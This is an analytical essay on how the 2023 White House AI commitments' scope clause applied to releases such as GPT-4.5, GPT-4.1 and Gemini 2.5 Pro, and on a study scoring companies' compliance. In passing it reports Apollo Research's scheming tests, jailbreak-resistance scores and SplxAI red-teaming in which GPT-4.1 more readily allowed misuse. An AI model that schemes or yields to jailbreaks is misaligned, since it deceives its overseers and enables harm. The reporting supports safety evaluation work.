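OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a "research preview", at first only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. OpenAI (2025) called it "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet" on the first page of the system card, but wrote six pages later that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model".

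OpenAI justified this by saying that GPT-4.5 introduced no frontier capabilities that the company's earlier reasoning models lacked, and that it scored below o1, o3-mini and Deep Research on most preparedness evaluations. These evaluations are part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for measuring and limiting catastrophic risks.

Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reported for Fortune that the company deleted the line within hours "for reasons unclear". VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases GPT-4.5* describes the earlier version as a leak before the official announcement, so OpenAI may never have meant to publish that wording. OpenAI still calls GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model on the card's web page.

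Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*, a newsletter article published soon after the launch, disputed the deleted line. It argued that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model, though not an exciting one, because it was the biggest model the public had been able to try. The disagreement is about how to measure power. GPT-4.5 was at or near the frontier in size or training compute, but it was behind on test results, scoring about five points below o1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

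In both of its grounds, OpenAI compared GPT-4.5 only with its own models, although the July text calls for a comparison with the whole industry. The result is the same, because a model weaker than its developer's best released model is also weaker than the industry's best. Anthropic had also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier that week, and Kahn wrote that GPT-4.5 seemed to trail it, based on scores users had posted online.

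GPT-4.5 was probably out of scope on the moving reading, but it was in scope on the fixed reading because it scored almost 12 points more than GPT-4.

OpenAI published a full safety report on GPT-4.5 on launch day, whether or not the commitments required one. OpenAI rated the model "medium" risk overall, partly because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Two outside groups also tested the model. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour, found that GPT-4.5 scored lower than o1 on its tests of scheming but higher than GPT-4o. METR had access to an earlier version for seven days and estimated that it would succeed half the time on tasks of about 30 minutes.

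The red-teaming was less thorough. OpenAI reused sets of difficult prompts from its red-teaming of o3-mini and Deep Research instead of asking people to attack GPT-4.5. It said the prompts were still informative because no model had come close to a perfect score on them. If the commitments covered GPT-4.5, this was a weak way to meet the one that calls for "independent domain experts", though Apollo and METR were independent.

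The results also show why a model behind the frontier may still need a report. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to known methods of getting round safeguards, GPT-4.5 scored 0.34 and o1, the more capable model, scored 0.87. GPT-4.5 was much easier to misuse by these methods, so readers could not have relied on o1's results and assumed that a weaker model would be safer.

### GPT-4.1

OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 less than seven weeks later, with two smaller versions, mini and nano. All three were available only through the API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* claimed the new models beat GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini "across the board". OpenAI published no system card for any of them.

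Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that OpenAI justified releasing GPT-4.1 without a report by saying it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. They pointed out that OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o, but below the level at which it would refuse to release a model. GPT-4.1 was more capable than GPT-4o, and without a report the public could not tell whether it had reached that level.

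OpenAI's own benchmark results mostly support its description. GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 74.3% for o1 and 87.3% for o3-mini. On difficult science questions it scored 66.3%, about ten points below both o1 and o3-mini. However, it completed 54.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in existing programs, the best result of any model in OpenAI's comparison. The company also claimed a new record on a test of understanding long videos.

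If "overall" means better on average, GPT-4.1 was probably behind o1 and o3-mini, and it did not set a record on the ECI. It was further behind o3, which OpenAI compared it with. But the July text refers to "currently released models", and o3 came out on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1. The correct comparison on 14 April was with o1 or with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been available for three weeks. The comparison with o3 gives the same answer, so OpenAI's mistake did not help its case.

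On the fixed reading, GPT-4.1 was clearly in scope, because GPT-4o had already passed the original GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 mini was probably in scope too, because OpenAI described it as equal to or better than GPT-4o on tests of intelligence. GPT-4.1 nano probably wasn't, since it scored 80.1% on the MMLU knowledge test, below GPT-4's score of about 86%.

According to the GPT-4.1 announcement, OpenAI had been adding many of the model's improvements to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and planned to add more. It published no report for those gradual changes either, and the commitments cover only new models. A company could therefore release much the same improvements as a new model, which might need a report, or as a series of updates, which would not.

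### OpenAI's appeal to the 2023 limit

OpenAI explicitly cited the scope clause. In late April, CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* reported that when the outlet asked OpenAI to clarify its policies, a spokesperson referred it to two documents. One was the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI had revised that month to focus on severe harms and on releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous level of capability. The other was a 2023 post on AI governance, from which CyberScoop quoted the phrase "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

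That phrase comes from the scope clause. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said in the post that it would prioritise its testing resources on models above the frontier. The post is evidently OpenAI's reprint of the July text, and that reprint contains no statement about priorities. The scope clause limits what the companies promised, and they are free to test and report on models outside it.

The spokesperson's answer is some of the best evidence of how a signatory understood the word "current". Citing the clause helps OpenAI only if "current" refers to the frontier at the time of each release. If it meant the frontier in July 2023, the commitments would have covered GPT-4.1, and the spokesperson would have been directing a journalist to a promise the company had just broken.

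This evidence comes from one company, through a journalist's paraphrase of an unnamed spokesperson, almost two years after the signing. By then OpenAI also had an obvious interest in the narrower reading. The evidence doesn't show that Google, Meta or the White House understood the clause in the same way. Still, OpenAI would find it awkward to adopt the fixed reading later, after publicly relying on the moving one in 2025.

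### The critics of GPT-4.1

SplxAI, a company that sells red-teaming, ran its own tests of GPT-4.1. It set up a financial advice chatbot with 11 security rules and simulated more than 1,000 conversations. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow deliberate misuse.

Some of this was probably due to how the researchers had written their instructions. OpenAI had warned developers that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions, and SplxAI got better results when it started again and followed that advice, but this took its team four or five hours. Dominik Jurinčić, a data scientist at SplxAI, told CyberScoop that GPT-4.1 was very good at specific tasks and that the hard part was listing everything it must not do. Ordinary businesses would be more likely to reuse their old instructions.

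SplxAI's test is relevant to OpenAI's argument, although SplxAI has a commercial reason to find problems and an AI financial adviser that strays off topic is far less dangerous than a biological weapon. A model less capable than o3 probably can't do anything dangerous that o3 can't, so o3's tests set a rough upper limit on what GPT-4.1 could contribute to a serious attack. But they provide little information about how easily GPT-4.1 can be misused, which depends on its own training. Jurinčić also thought OpenAI's distinction made little sense in practice, because the company had promoted GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o and many businesses would switch to it.

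Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made a narrower criticism after the company revised its Preparedness Framework. He accepted that people could disagree about whether a company needs to test fine-tuned models, and he thought dropping a commitment was better than keeping it and ignoring it. But he added, "I'd like OpenAI to be clearer about having backed off this previous commitment." The same criticism applies to the scope clause. OpenAI may have been entitled to skip the report, but it explained this after the release, through a spokesperson's replies to journalists.

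The company gave a fuller public explanation on 14 May 2025, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying users. Windows Central's *Am I crazy or is GPT-4.1 the best model for coding?* quotes Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. He wrote that the model was a notable improvement but added no new kinds of input or output, or new ways to use it, and was no more intelligent than o3. He argued that its safety considerations, though substantial, were therefore different from those of a frontier model.

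Only Heidecke's second reason, the comparison with o3, matches the scope clause. The July text concerns overall power, and a model can exceed the frontier without accepting a new kind of input. The comparison was stronger on 14 May than a month earlier, because people could by then use o3. It is arguable whether OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to the public in April or in May, but any developer could use it in April, and the commitment does not require a release to reach consumers.

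On the same day, OpenAI opened its safety evaluations hub, a web page that covers harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), hallucinations (invented facts) and the instruction hierarchy, according to *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025). In *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, Engadget expected the company to update the page regularly, whereas a system card mostly describes a model at its launch.

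Some test results for GPT-4.1 were public by then. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* reported that it was worse than o3 and GPT-4o mini at resisting the sophisticated jailbreaks that researchers use. This agrees with SplxAI's finding from a different kind of test.

The hub would not satisfy the reporting commitment for a model in scope, because none of its four subjects covers whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. However, if GPT-4.1 was out of scope, the hub went beyond what OpenAI had promised.

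### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental on 25 March 2025, and anyone could use it for free. Google said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety testing that day.

Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI, called the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the most irresponsible in recent memory and accused Google of breaking a promise to the American government. It argued that the model was "clearly in scope" because the July text covers models more powerful than the industry frontier, and Google had itself described the model as "state-of-the-art on a wide range of benchmarks". It added that without a report, outsiders could not know whether Google had done any safety tests. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models might soon help people build biological weapons, and Google was claiming to have a better model.

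The argument is sound on every reading of the clause. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more capable than the models of July 2023 and better than any earlier Google model. It also set a new record on the ECI, 2.2 points ahead of o1. That lead is within the margin of error, so Google could in theory have replied that its model only matched the frontier, but that would have been hard to argue after it had advertised meaningful margins. GPT-4.5 was harder to classify because OpenAI had played it down.

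Google gave different explanations over the next three weeks. On 2 April, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental". PauseAI is a campaign group that opposes the rapid development of AI.

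Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 9 April. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, judged that the White House commitments "almost certainly" covered the model. They also reported that Google had made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and that it had not answered their question about whether British or American government testers had seen the model. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them that nobody would accept a car or a plane whose maker planned to look into safety later.

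Google published a six-page model card on 16 April, when it released the model again under the name Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview. PauseAI describes this version as essentially the same as the experimental one. A Google spokesperson told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion the company had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate". The spokesperson said that a longer technical report would follow when the final version was ready, and that Google would produce such reports "once per model family".

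Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington policy group, called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked key results, such as whether testers got instructions for biological weapons out of the model. He suggested that Google might have released its most powerful model before it had finished testing it, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until every Google user had access. He also worried that a single report per model family would leave out fine-tuned versions, which can behave very differently from the original.

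The reporting commitment requires reports to include the results of adversarial testing and safety evaluations in areas such as dangerous capabilities. If Bankston's description is right, the card of 16 April only partly met the commitment, and Google completed its report only when it published a longer document in late June, three months after the model's first release.

Bankston criticised several companies, but the scope clause applies to them differently. Nolan and Kahn mention complaints that Meta's report on its Llama 4 models, released that April, was too short and lacked detail. No Meta model ever set a record on the ECI, so on the moving reading the 2023 commitments did not require Meta to publish a report on Llama 4. They did require Google to publish a full report on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

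### The British lawmakers' letter

The dispute continued after Google published its longer report. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported on the letter and the company's reply.

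The letter relies on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that Google signed in Seoul, which have their own definition of frontier AI, rather than on the 2023 text. This was a natural choice for British politicians, since their government had co-hosted the Seoul summit and had no part in the White House agreement, and it gave them a stronger case. PauseAI based its complaint on two of the Seoul promises: to assess a model's risks before deploying it, considering outside evaluations as appropriate, and to explain how, if at all, outside bodies, including governments, take part in assessing those risks.

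Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention outside testing. On 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them, and PauseAI complained that none of the reports up to June named them. The July 2023 text would have been less useful on this point, because it requires companies to draw on independent experts and disclose their red-teaming procedures, but not to identify the experts or reveal whether a government was among them.

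Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. The statement Nolan quotes does not specify whether the institute checked the model before or after its release in March. The timing matters because the promise PauseAI cited was to assess risks before deployment.

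The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, publish evaluation reports on a set timetable, and name its outside testers and the dates of their work. The first two requests would close gaps that also exist in the 2023 commitments.

### "Preview" and "experimental"

The commitments require reports only for "new significant model public releases", and the drafters did not define a public release, so a company can argue that a preview or an experiment doesn't count yet. This argument has some merit because developers often give an unfinished model to a limited group to find its faults, and a report written then might be out of date by the time the final version appears.

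The "experimental" label poorly describes what Google did. People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental without applying or paying. Kahn and Nolan noted that Google was also making the model widely available to American college students while it was still a "preview". Any risks the model posed to the public were present from 25 March, regardless of the label.

The July 2023 text suggests that its drafters understood "released" broadly, because it lists Amazon's Titan, which was still in limited preview, as a released model. By that standard, a free model open to everyone in March 2025 had also been released. This evidence is not conclusive, because the drafters may not have known Titan's status, and the clause that lists Titan uses "released" while the reporting commitment uses "public releases".

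OpenAI's handling of GPT-4.5 shows that a company can report on a preview without much trouble. OpenAI called the model a research preview, restricted it at first to its most expensive subscription and published the system card the same day. GPT-4.5 remained a preview in the API. In April, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from the API on 14 July because GPT-4.1 was as good or better at many important tasks and much cheaper. If reports were due only on final versions, OpenAI would never have had to publish one for the version developers used.

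### A promise without a deadline

The reporting commitment sets no deadline, so on a literal reading Google kept its promise once it had published everything the commitment lists, even if the report on a model from March appeared in June. Google's Seoul commitment to report a model's capabilities publicly has no deadline either. Even PauseAI, which had every reason to put its case strongly, claimed only that the late card violated the "spirit" of the promise on risk assessment. It used the word "explicitly" only for the missing information about governments.

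Deep Research had raised the same question a few weeks earlier. OpenAI launched it without a system card but published one weeks later, and cited that card in the GPT-4.5 system card of 27 February. Transformer noted that OpenAI had at least provided some information about its safety testing when asked. According to Interconnects, Deep Research ran on o3. OpenAI did not release o3 as a separate model until April, when it set a new record on the ECI. Deep Research was therefore probably in scope on any reading, although it is a system built around a model and the reporting commitment refers to models.

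There are good reasons to reject the literal reading. People generally understand a promise to inform them as a promise to do so while the information is still useful. The commitment opens with the statement that users should understand the systems they use, and a report can't help them do that until it is published. Models also have short lives. GPT-4.5 lasted 137 days in the API, so a company with no deadline could publish its report after customers had stopped using the model.

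A company that wanted more time could have asked for it, for example by promising a report within two months of each release, or a round of tests on its strongest model every four months regardless of what it launched. The seven companies instead accepted open-ended wording, and it seems fair that they bear the consequences of its vagueness.

But requiring a report on launch day may not be the best rule. A strict deadline could lead staff to rush their evaluations or neglect more urgent safety work, and a month's delay would do the public fairly little harm. Launch day may not be the most dangerous moment either, if a company has already been using the model internally for months. The 2023 reporting commitment does not cover internal use, so a better deadline would not address that risk.

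The delay is most worrying because it suggests that Google's safety tests were incomplete, as Bankston suspected. A company that has finished its tests should be able to publish a summary quickly, and Google went three weeks without publishing one. Google insisted that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, and a slow internal review could also explain the delay. Without a report, outsiders could not tell which explanation was right.

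### How OpenAI documented later models

OpenAI published no safety information for GPT-4.1 at launch, but it has since done so for other models that were not its strongest. In November 2025 it released GPT-5.1, which set no record on the ECI, with an addendum to an existing system card. The addendum gave updated results for OpenAI's standard safety tests, which now included conversations with people who showed signs of delusion, mania or emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

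GPT-5.5 Instant is a closer comparison with GPT-4.1. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and the stronger GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, so it could have argued that Instant, presumably a weaker model, was not at the frontier. It still published a separate *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, dated 4 May 2026, with sections on disallowed content, jailbreaks and answers to health questions. By October 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also listed addenda for updates to existing models. The scope clause required none of this under the reading OpenAI had relied on in 2025, in which the frontier moves as stronger models are released.

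GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest ECI score of any model when it came out, but OpenAI (2026) said in the GPT-5.5 card that Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses more computation in parallel to answer each question. OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tested Pro separately only where it thought the setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

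If Pro is only a setting, a company could argue that it is not a "new model" and needs no separate red-teaming, even though it is more powerful than any other model on the market. OpenAI did not need that argument, because GPT-5.5 also beat the previous record and had its own card. The argument would matter if a company released a model that was out of scope and added such a setting months later.

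## How outside assessors dealt with the limit

Outside assessors mostly judged the signatories without applying the scope clause. In the fullest assessment, Wang and colleagues quoted both versions of the clause but scored each company on a single flagship model without checking whether that model was in scope. Some companies therefore lost points for failing to document things they had probably never promised to do. Inflection and Palantir, the two weak scorers examined below, would not score much better without those items, because they also did badly on the commitments without a scope limit.

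### The scoring study

Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the wording of the White House text. One indicator is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Each of the 16 companies earned a point for an indicator if its own documents, published by 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

The researchers did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A zero could therefore mean that the company did nothing, that it did something privately, or that the researchers missed the document. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under the reporting commitment.

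Two researchers separately scored all 480 items and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, before the whole team settled the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' ambiguous wording and to uncertainty about how the commitments apply to each company.

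OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), and Apple lowest, with four (13.3%). The two versions of the study report different averages. The shorter version, published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI and ethics, gives 53.3% in its results and 54% in its abstract. The longer version gives 52.3% and 52%, but the individual scores in its table add up to 256 of 480 points, or 53.3%, so that is probably the right figure.

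According to the conference version, the July signatories averaged 69.0% and the September signatories 44.6%. If companies did only what the scope clauses required, the September group should have done better, because its baseline is usually lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments better matched what the July companies were already doing.

### One flagship per company

When an indicator concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored the company's flagship at the end of 2024. They defined this as the model they judged "most salient and/or capable", taking into account how the company described it. They chose o1 for OpenAI, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. For companies that generally don't build models, they chose a product, such as Palantir's AIP platform.

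They base the choice partly on the commitments. In the conference version, they note that the September text focuses on each company's "most advanced model" and that the July text names several companies' flagships. (The longer version mistakenly attributes the named models to the September text.) They also argue that companies build most of their AI products on their flagships, but acknowledge that other models may be in scope too.

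The argument works fairly well for the September text. A company's best model was usually better at release than its previous best, so it would have been in scope. But the July text exempted the flagships it names.

If the baseline in the July commitments rises with the industry's best models, OpenAI's o1 is the only flagship model from the seven companies that signed in July that was clearly in scope. The largest version of Google's Gemini 1.0 is a doubtful case. Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out after o1-mini had set a higher record on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection never set a record on the index.

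Some of the study's choices were also questionable. It treated Gemini 1.0 as Google's flagship, although Google had released the stronger Gemini 1.5 Pro earlier in 2024. Amazon's flagship was Nova, but the evidence of its internal red-teaming was a description of tests that included the older Titan models. The study gave OpenAI a labelling point for a tool that recognises images made by DALL-E 3, although OpenAI's flagship, o1, does not make images.

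### The 19 indicators under the limit

Nineteen of the 30 indicators belong to the five commitments that the scope clause limits. The averages below come from the individual scores in the longer version.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Weight security | 3 | 23% |
| Vulnerability reporting | 2 | 34% |
| Labelling | 4 | 92% |
| Public reports | 7 | 64% |
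| **All five limited commitments** | **19** | **56%** |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% |
| Societal-risk research | 4 | 55% |
| Social problems | 3 | 35% |
| **All three commitments without a limit** | **11** | **49%** |

On the strictest reading, the number is 18, because the limit does not apply to the promise to work with industry on a labelling framework. It may also not apply to the option of adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme.

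If a company had no model above its baseline, the indicators subject to the limit did not apply to it. An assessor could give the company zero for each of these indicators that lacked evidence, leave them all out of the total, or award every point, reasoning that the company had broken no promise. Wang and colleagues mostly gave zeros but sometimes awarded the points.

### Inflection and Palantir

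Inflection, a July signatory, earned 11 of the 30 points, eight of them on the 19 indicators subject to the limit. Of those eight, one was for a small trial bounty programme, three were for reporting its model's abilities, limitations and prohibited uses, and four were for labelling, because its flagship model made no audio or images. It lost all three points for red-teaming, all three for weight security, one for vulnerability reporting and four for public reports.

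Inflection had described tests by its own safety team and by outside experts, but Wang and colleagues found too little detail to award the red-teaming points. Probably none of these 11 zeros reflects a broken commitment, because Inflection-2.5 fell short of GPT-4 and there is no good evidence that any later Inflection model passed the July 2023 baseline.

The zero for vulnerability reporting would be odd even for a model in scope. The commitment lets companies choose between two options, but the study has a separate indicator for each. Inflection set up a bounty and lost a point because it had no existing programme to extend. Four other companies, including Google and Meta, also received half marks for choosing only one option.

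Inflection did no better on the other 11 indicators. It earned three points, for joining a government-run safety consortium, giving its safety team the authority to block malicious users, and working with the child-protection organisation Thorn.

Palantir, which signed the commitments in September 2023, mainly sells software that organisations use to work with their data. Wang and colleagues gave it all three weight-security points by default because, to their knowledge, it was "not a frontier model developer". They gave it no points for red-teaming or vulnerability reporting, although the same reasoning would apply to those commitments if Palantir had no model in scope.

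That reasoning also fits the July text better than the September text Palantir signed, which compares a company's new models with its own best model rather than the frontier. It would have been better to ask whether Palantir had produced a model of its own and then a stronger one.

Palantir's default points also explain some of the study's conflicting figures. With them, Palantir scores 46.7% and the 16 companies average 22.9% on weight security. Without them, Palantir scores 36.7% and the average is 16.7%.

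The table shows how much the treatment of the limited indicators matters if neither company had a model in scope.

| Company | As scored in the study | 19 indicators left out | Full marks for all 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | 3 of 11 (27.3%) | 22 of 30 (73.3%) |
| Palantir | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 4 of 11 (36.4%) | 23 of 30 (76.7%) |

Awarding the points by default would put Inflection level with Microsoft and Palantir level with Google, an absurd measure of how careful the companies are. Leaving those indicators out seems fairest, but the 11 that remain include some of the vaguest, such as whether a company has advanced privacy.

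### Default marks and published weights

Wang and colleagues gave full marks for labelling to eight companies whose flagship models do not produce audio or images: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. They describe such companies as satisfying the indicators "vacuously", since a company that makes no audio or images can't fail to label them.

This reasoning is sound, but it raises the average. The companies earned 32 of their 256 points from default marks for labelling. If those and Palantir's three points for weight security are removed from both the points earned and the points available, the companies score 221 of 445, or just under 50%. Labelling is also the only reason the limited commitments score higher than the others. Without it, their average falls from 56% to 46%.

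The eight companies that make audio or images still averaged about 84% for labelling, so the default marks don't fully explain the high result. Apple scored zero because it had not shown that it was labelling generated images, although it had announced plans to do so.

In weight security the problem is the reverse. Meta scored zero on all three indicators with Llama 3.3 as its flagship, although the commitment does not cover weights that a company has published. Nvidia, IBM and Stability AI also scored zero with flagships whose weights were public. The flagship was the wrong model to judge these companies on, though the zeros could be fair if they had unreleased models that were in scope and needed protection.

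### The case for the flagship shortcut

The best argument for scoring flagships is that it is feasible. To apply the clause strictly, the researchers would have had to list every release by 16 companies, decide what "current" means, choose a measure of power and decide which releases were significant. Each decision would have been open to dispute, and the two scorers disagreed on almost a quarter of the simpler questions they asked.

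The shortcut also fits the White House's public message, which did not mention a limit. A company has probably tested and documented its flagship more thoroughly than its other models, so if it can't show that it red-teamed the flagship, it is unlikely to have done better with its lesser models.

The testing and reporting commitments apply to every release in scope, but the study covers one model per company on one date. OpenAI earned many of its points from o1's system card, and lost none for apparently not publishing a card for GPT-4 Turbo or for publishing GPT-4o's late. A company could report fully on one model a year, neglect several others that were in scope, and get the same score as a company that reported on all of them.

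Wang and colleagues also judge both groups of signatories by much the same wording. To earn the point for red-teaming all the listed risks, a company had to cover all five areas. The excerpt they quote for this indicator lacks the words that limit the September signatories' duty to relevant risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point.

The scores are therefore better evidence of how much each company published about the practices in the commitments than of how many promises it kept. Apple's 13.3% is useful because it shows how little a company of its size had published, but it does not mean that Apple broke the other 86.7% of its commitments.

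### The one-year check and the companies' own reports

A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied. Heikkila's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) combined their answers with comments from outside researchers. The Benton Institute's summary of the article, published under the same title (2024), reports more red-teaming and watermarking, but also doubts about what the commitments themselves had changed.

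Wang and colleagues add that the check found less evidence of information sharing, vulnerability reporting and public reports. They say the companies explained their work commitment by commitment, and they do not mention anyone sorting models into those above and below the frontier. Their own study broadly agrees with the check's findings.

*Nonnecke weighs in on AI companies' self-regulation* (2024), a note from the university research centre CITRIS on its expert's part in the assessment, says that an executive order had "expanded the scope of the commitments". "Scope" here can only mean the range of government policy on AI, because Biden's order did not change the clause that the companies had accepted.

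Transformer's anniversary assessment, *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, called the companies' adherence "patchy" and described one of the promises as red-teaming "their models before deployment", which is broader than the commitment. Nine months later, Transformer's complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro did rely on the limiting clause.

By the time of the 2025 study, the seven July signatories and Salesforce had also published accounts of their own progress. Wang and colleagues single out Anthropic's page for praise because it lists every commitment the company has made and the action it took on each. The page also shows where the White House commitments overlap with later international ones.

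Wang and colleagues were less convinced by some of the other claims. Meta claimed to have met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but they gave points only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty programme but did not specify that it covered the company's AI systems. None of the disagreements they describe involves a company claiming that a model was out of scope.

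Some companies counted work on models that the clause exempted. Amazon included its red-teaming of Titan, and Inflection described testing models less capable than GPT-4. A company has little reason to mention the limit unless it is explaining a missing report, as OpenAI was with GPT-4.1.

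## How later pledges and laws define the frontier, and whether the 2023 limit still applies

Since 2023, companies and lawmakers have defined the frontier in several other ways. Later voluntary pledges, like the 2023 scope clause, compare a new model with the best existing ones, but they also cover models that only match the best. The laws mostly use training compute, and those in California and New York also use the developer's revenue. The same release can therefore be exempt from the 2023 commitments and covered by a law, or the reverse.

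The 2023 commitments have probably not expired. The companies intended them to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. By December 2026, laws in California and the European Union covered much of what the largest developers had promised, but neither jurisdiction required companies to pay outsiders for finding weaknesses, and many of the smaller signatories probably fell below the laws' thresholds.

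### The later definitions

| Document | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | Large models that exceed the most advanced existing ones and can do a wide variety of tasks | The Forum, when it admits members |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023, rescinded January 2025 | As an interim test, models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences | The Secretary of Commerce, who could replace the interim test |
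| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | General-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced models | Each company |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones; the law presumes this above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, though a developer can contest the presumption |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | The legislature sets the tests and each developer applies them |
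| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | The same tests as California's | The legislature, with a new state office that can make rules |

SB 53 also inspired a similar framework in Illinois, SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The report treats which companies to cover as a question California still has to settle as it implements SB 53.

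### Exceeding the best models, or matching them

The Frontier Model Forum's definition is close to the scope clause in the 2023 commitments, since both require a model to exceed the best existing ones, which leaves out GPT-4. This caused the Forum few problems because it used the definition to describe which companies could join, not which releases needed a safety report.

The Seoul commitments replaced "more powerful than" with "match or exceed", so a model that scores a fraction of a point below a rival's is still covered. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B narrowly missed the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It was outside the July 2023 commitments if the frontier they refer to moves over time, but it probably met the Seoul definition.

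The new wording also covers a model that is already on the market, as long as it remains among the best. However, "match" is no easier to measure than "exceed". Nobody has specified how close two models must be to match, or how many models count as the "most advanced". A rival five points behind the best model probably doesn't match if the group includes only that model, but it might if the group includes the best model from each of the five leading companies.

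The EU AI Act uses the same comparison but has a regulator apply it. A developer must notify the European Commission if its model was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, but may argue that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. No other definition in the table has both a number that companies can check in advance and a way to correct the result when that number is misleading.

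### Compute thresholds

A model above a compute threshold is covered even if a rival launched a stronger one the day before, and the developer doesn't have to choose benchmarks to compare them. OpenAI's defence of GPT-4.1, that other models were stronger, would be irrelevant under SB 53.

The drawback of California's threshold is that it excludes powerful models that developers trained efficiently. By Epoch AI's speculative estimate, training GPT-5 took only about two thirds of the compute needed to reach it. The European threshold is ten times lower and would cover GPT-5. It would also cover GPT-4, which the scope clause of the 2023 commitments exempted. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

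Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* otherwise praises SB 53, but warns that the law's fixed threshold could drift away from the abilities it was meant to capture, because the efficiency of training methods often doubles every 16 months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in September 2025, when California enacted the law, would take half as many in January 2027 and a quarter as many by May 2028.

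The law firm Orrick raises the opposite concern in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which points out that faster chips and continued investment could take more models over the threshold, so that the law covers developers who are nowhere near the frontier. Both problems could occur at once, since the threshold could cover a poorly made model with a large budget and miss a better one from a more careful team.

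California's remedy is an annual review in which the state's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. An earlier draft gave the Attorney General a role in updating the definitions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but lawmakers removed it. The threshold is therefore likely to change slowly, if at all.

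*California SB 53* (2025) leaves some models out. In its findings, the Legislature accepted that models "behind the frontier" might one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. The White House gave no such warning about the models it exempted in 2023.

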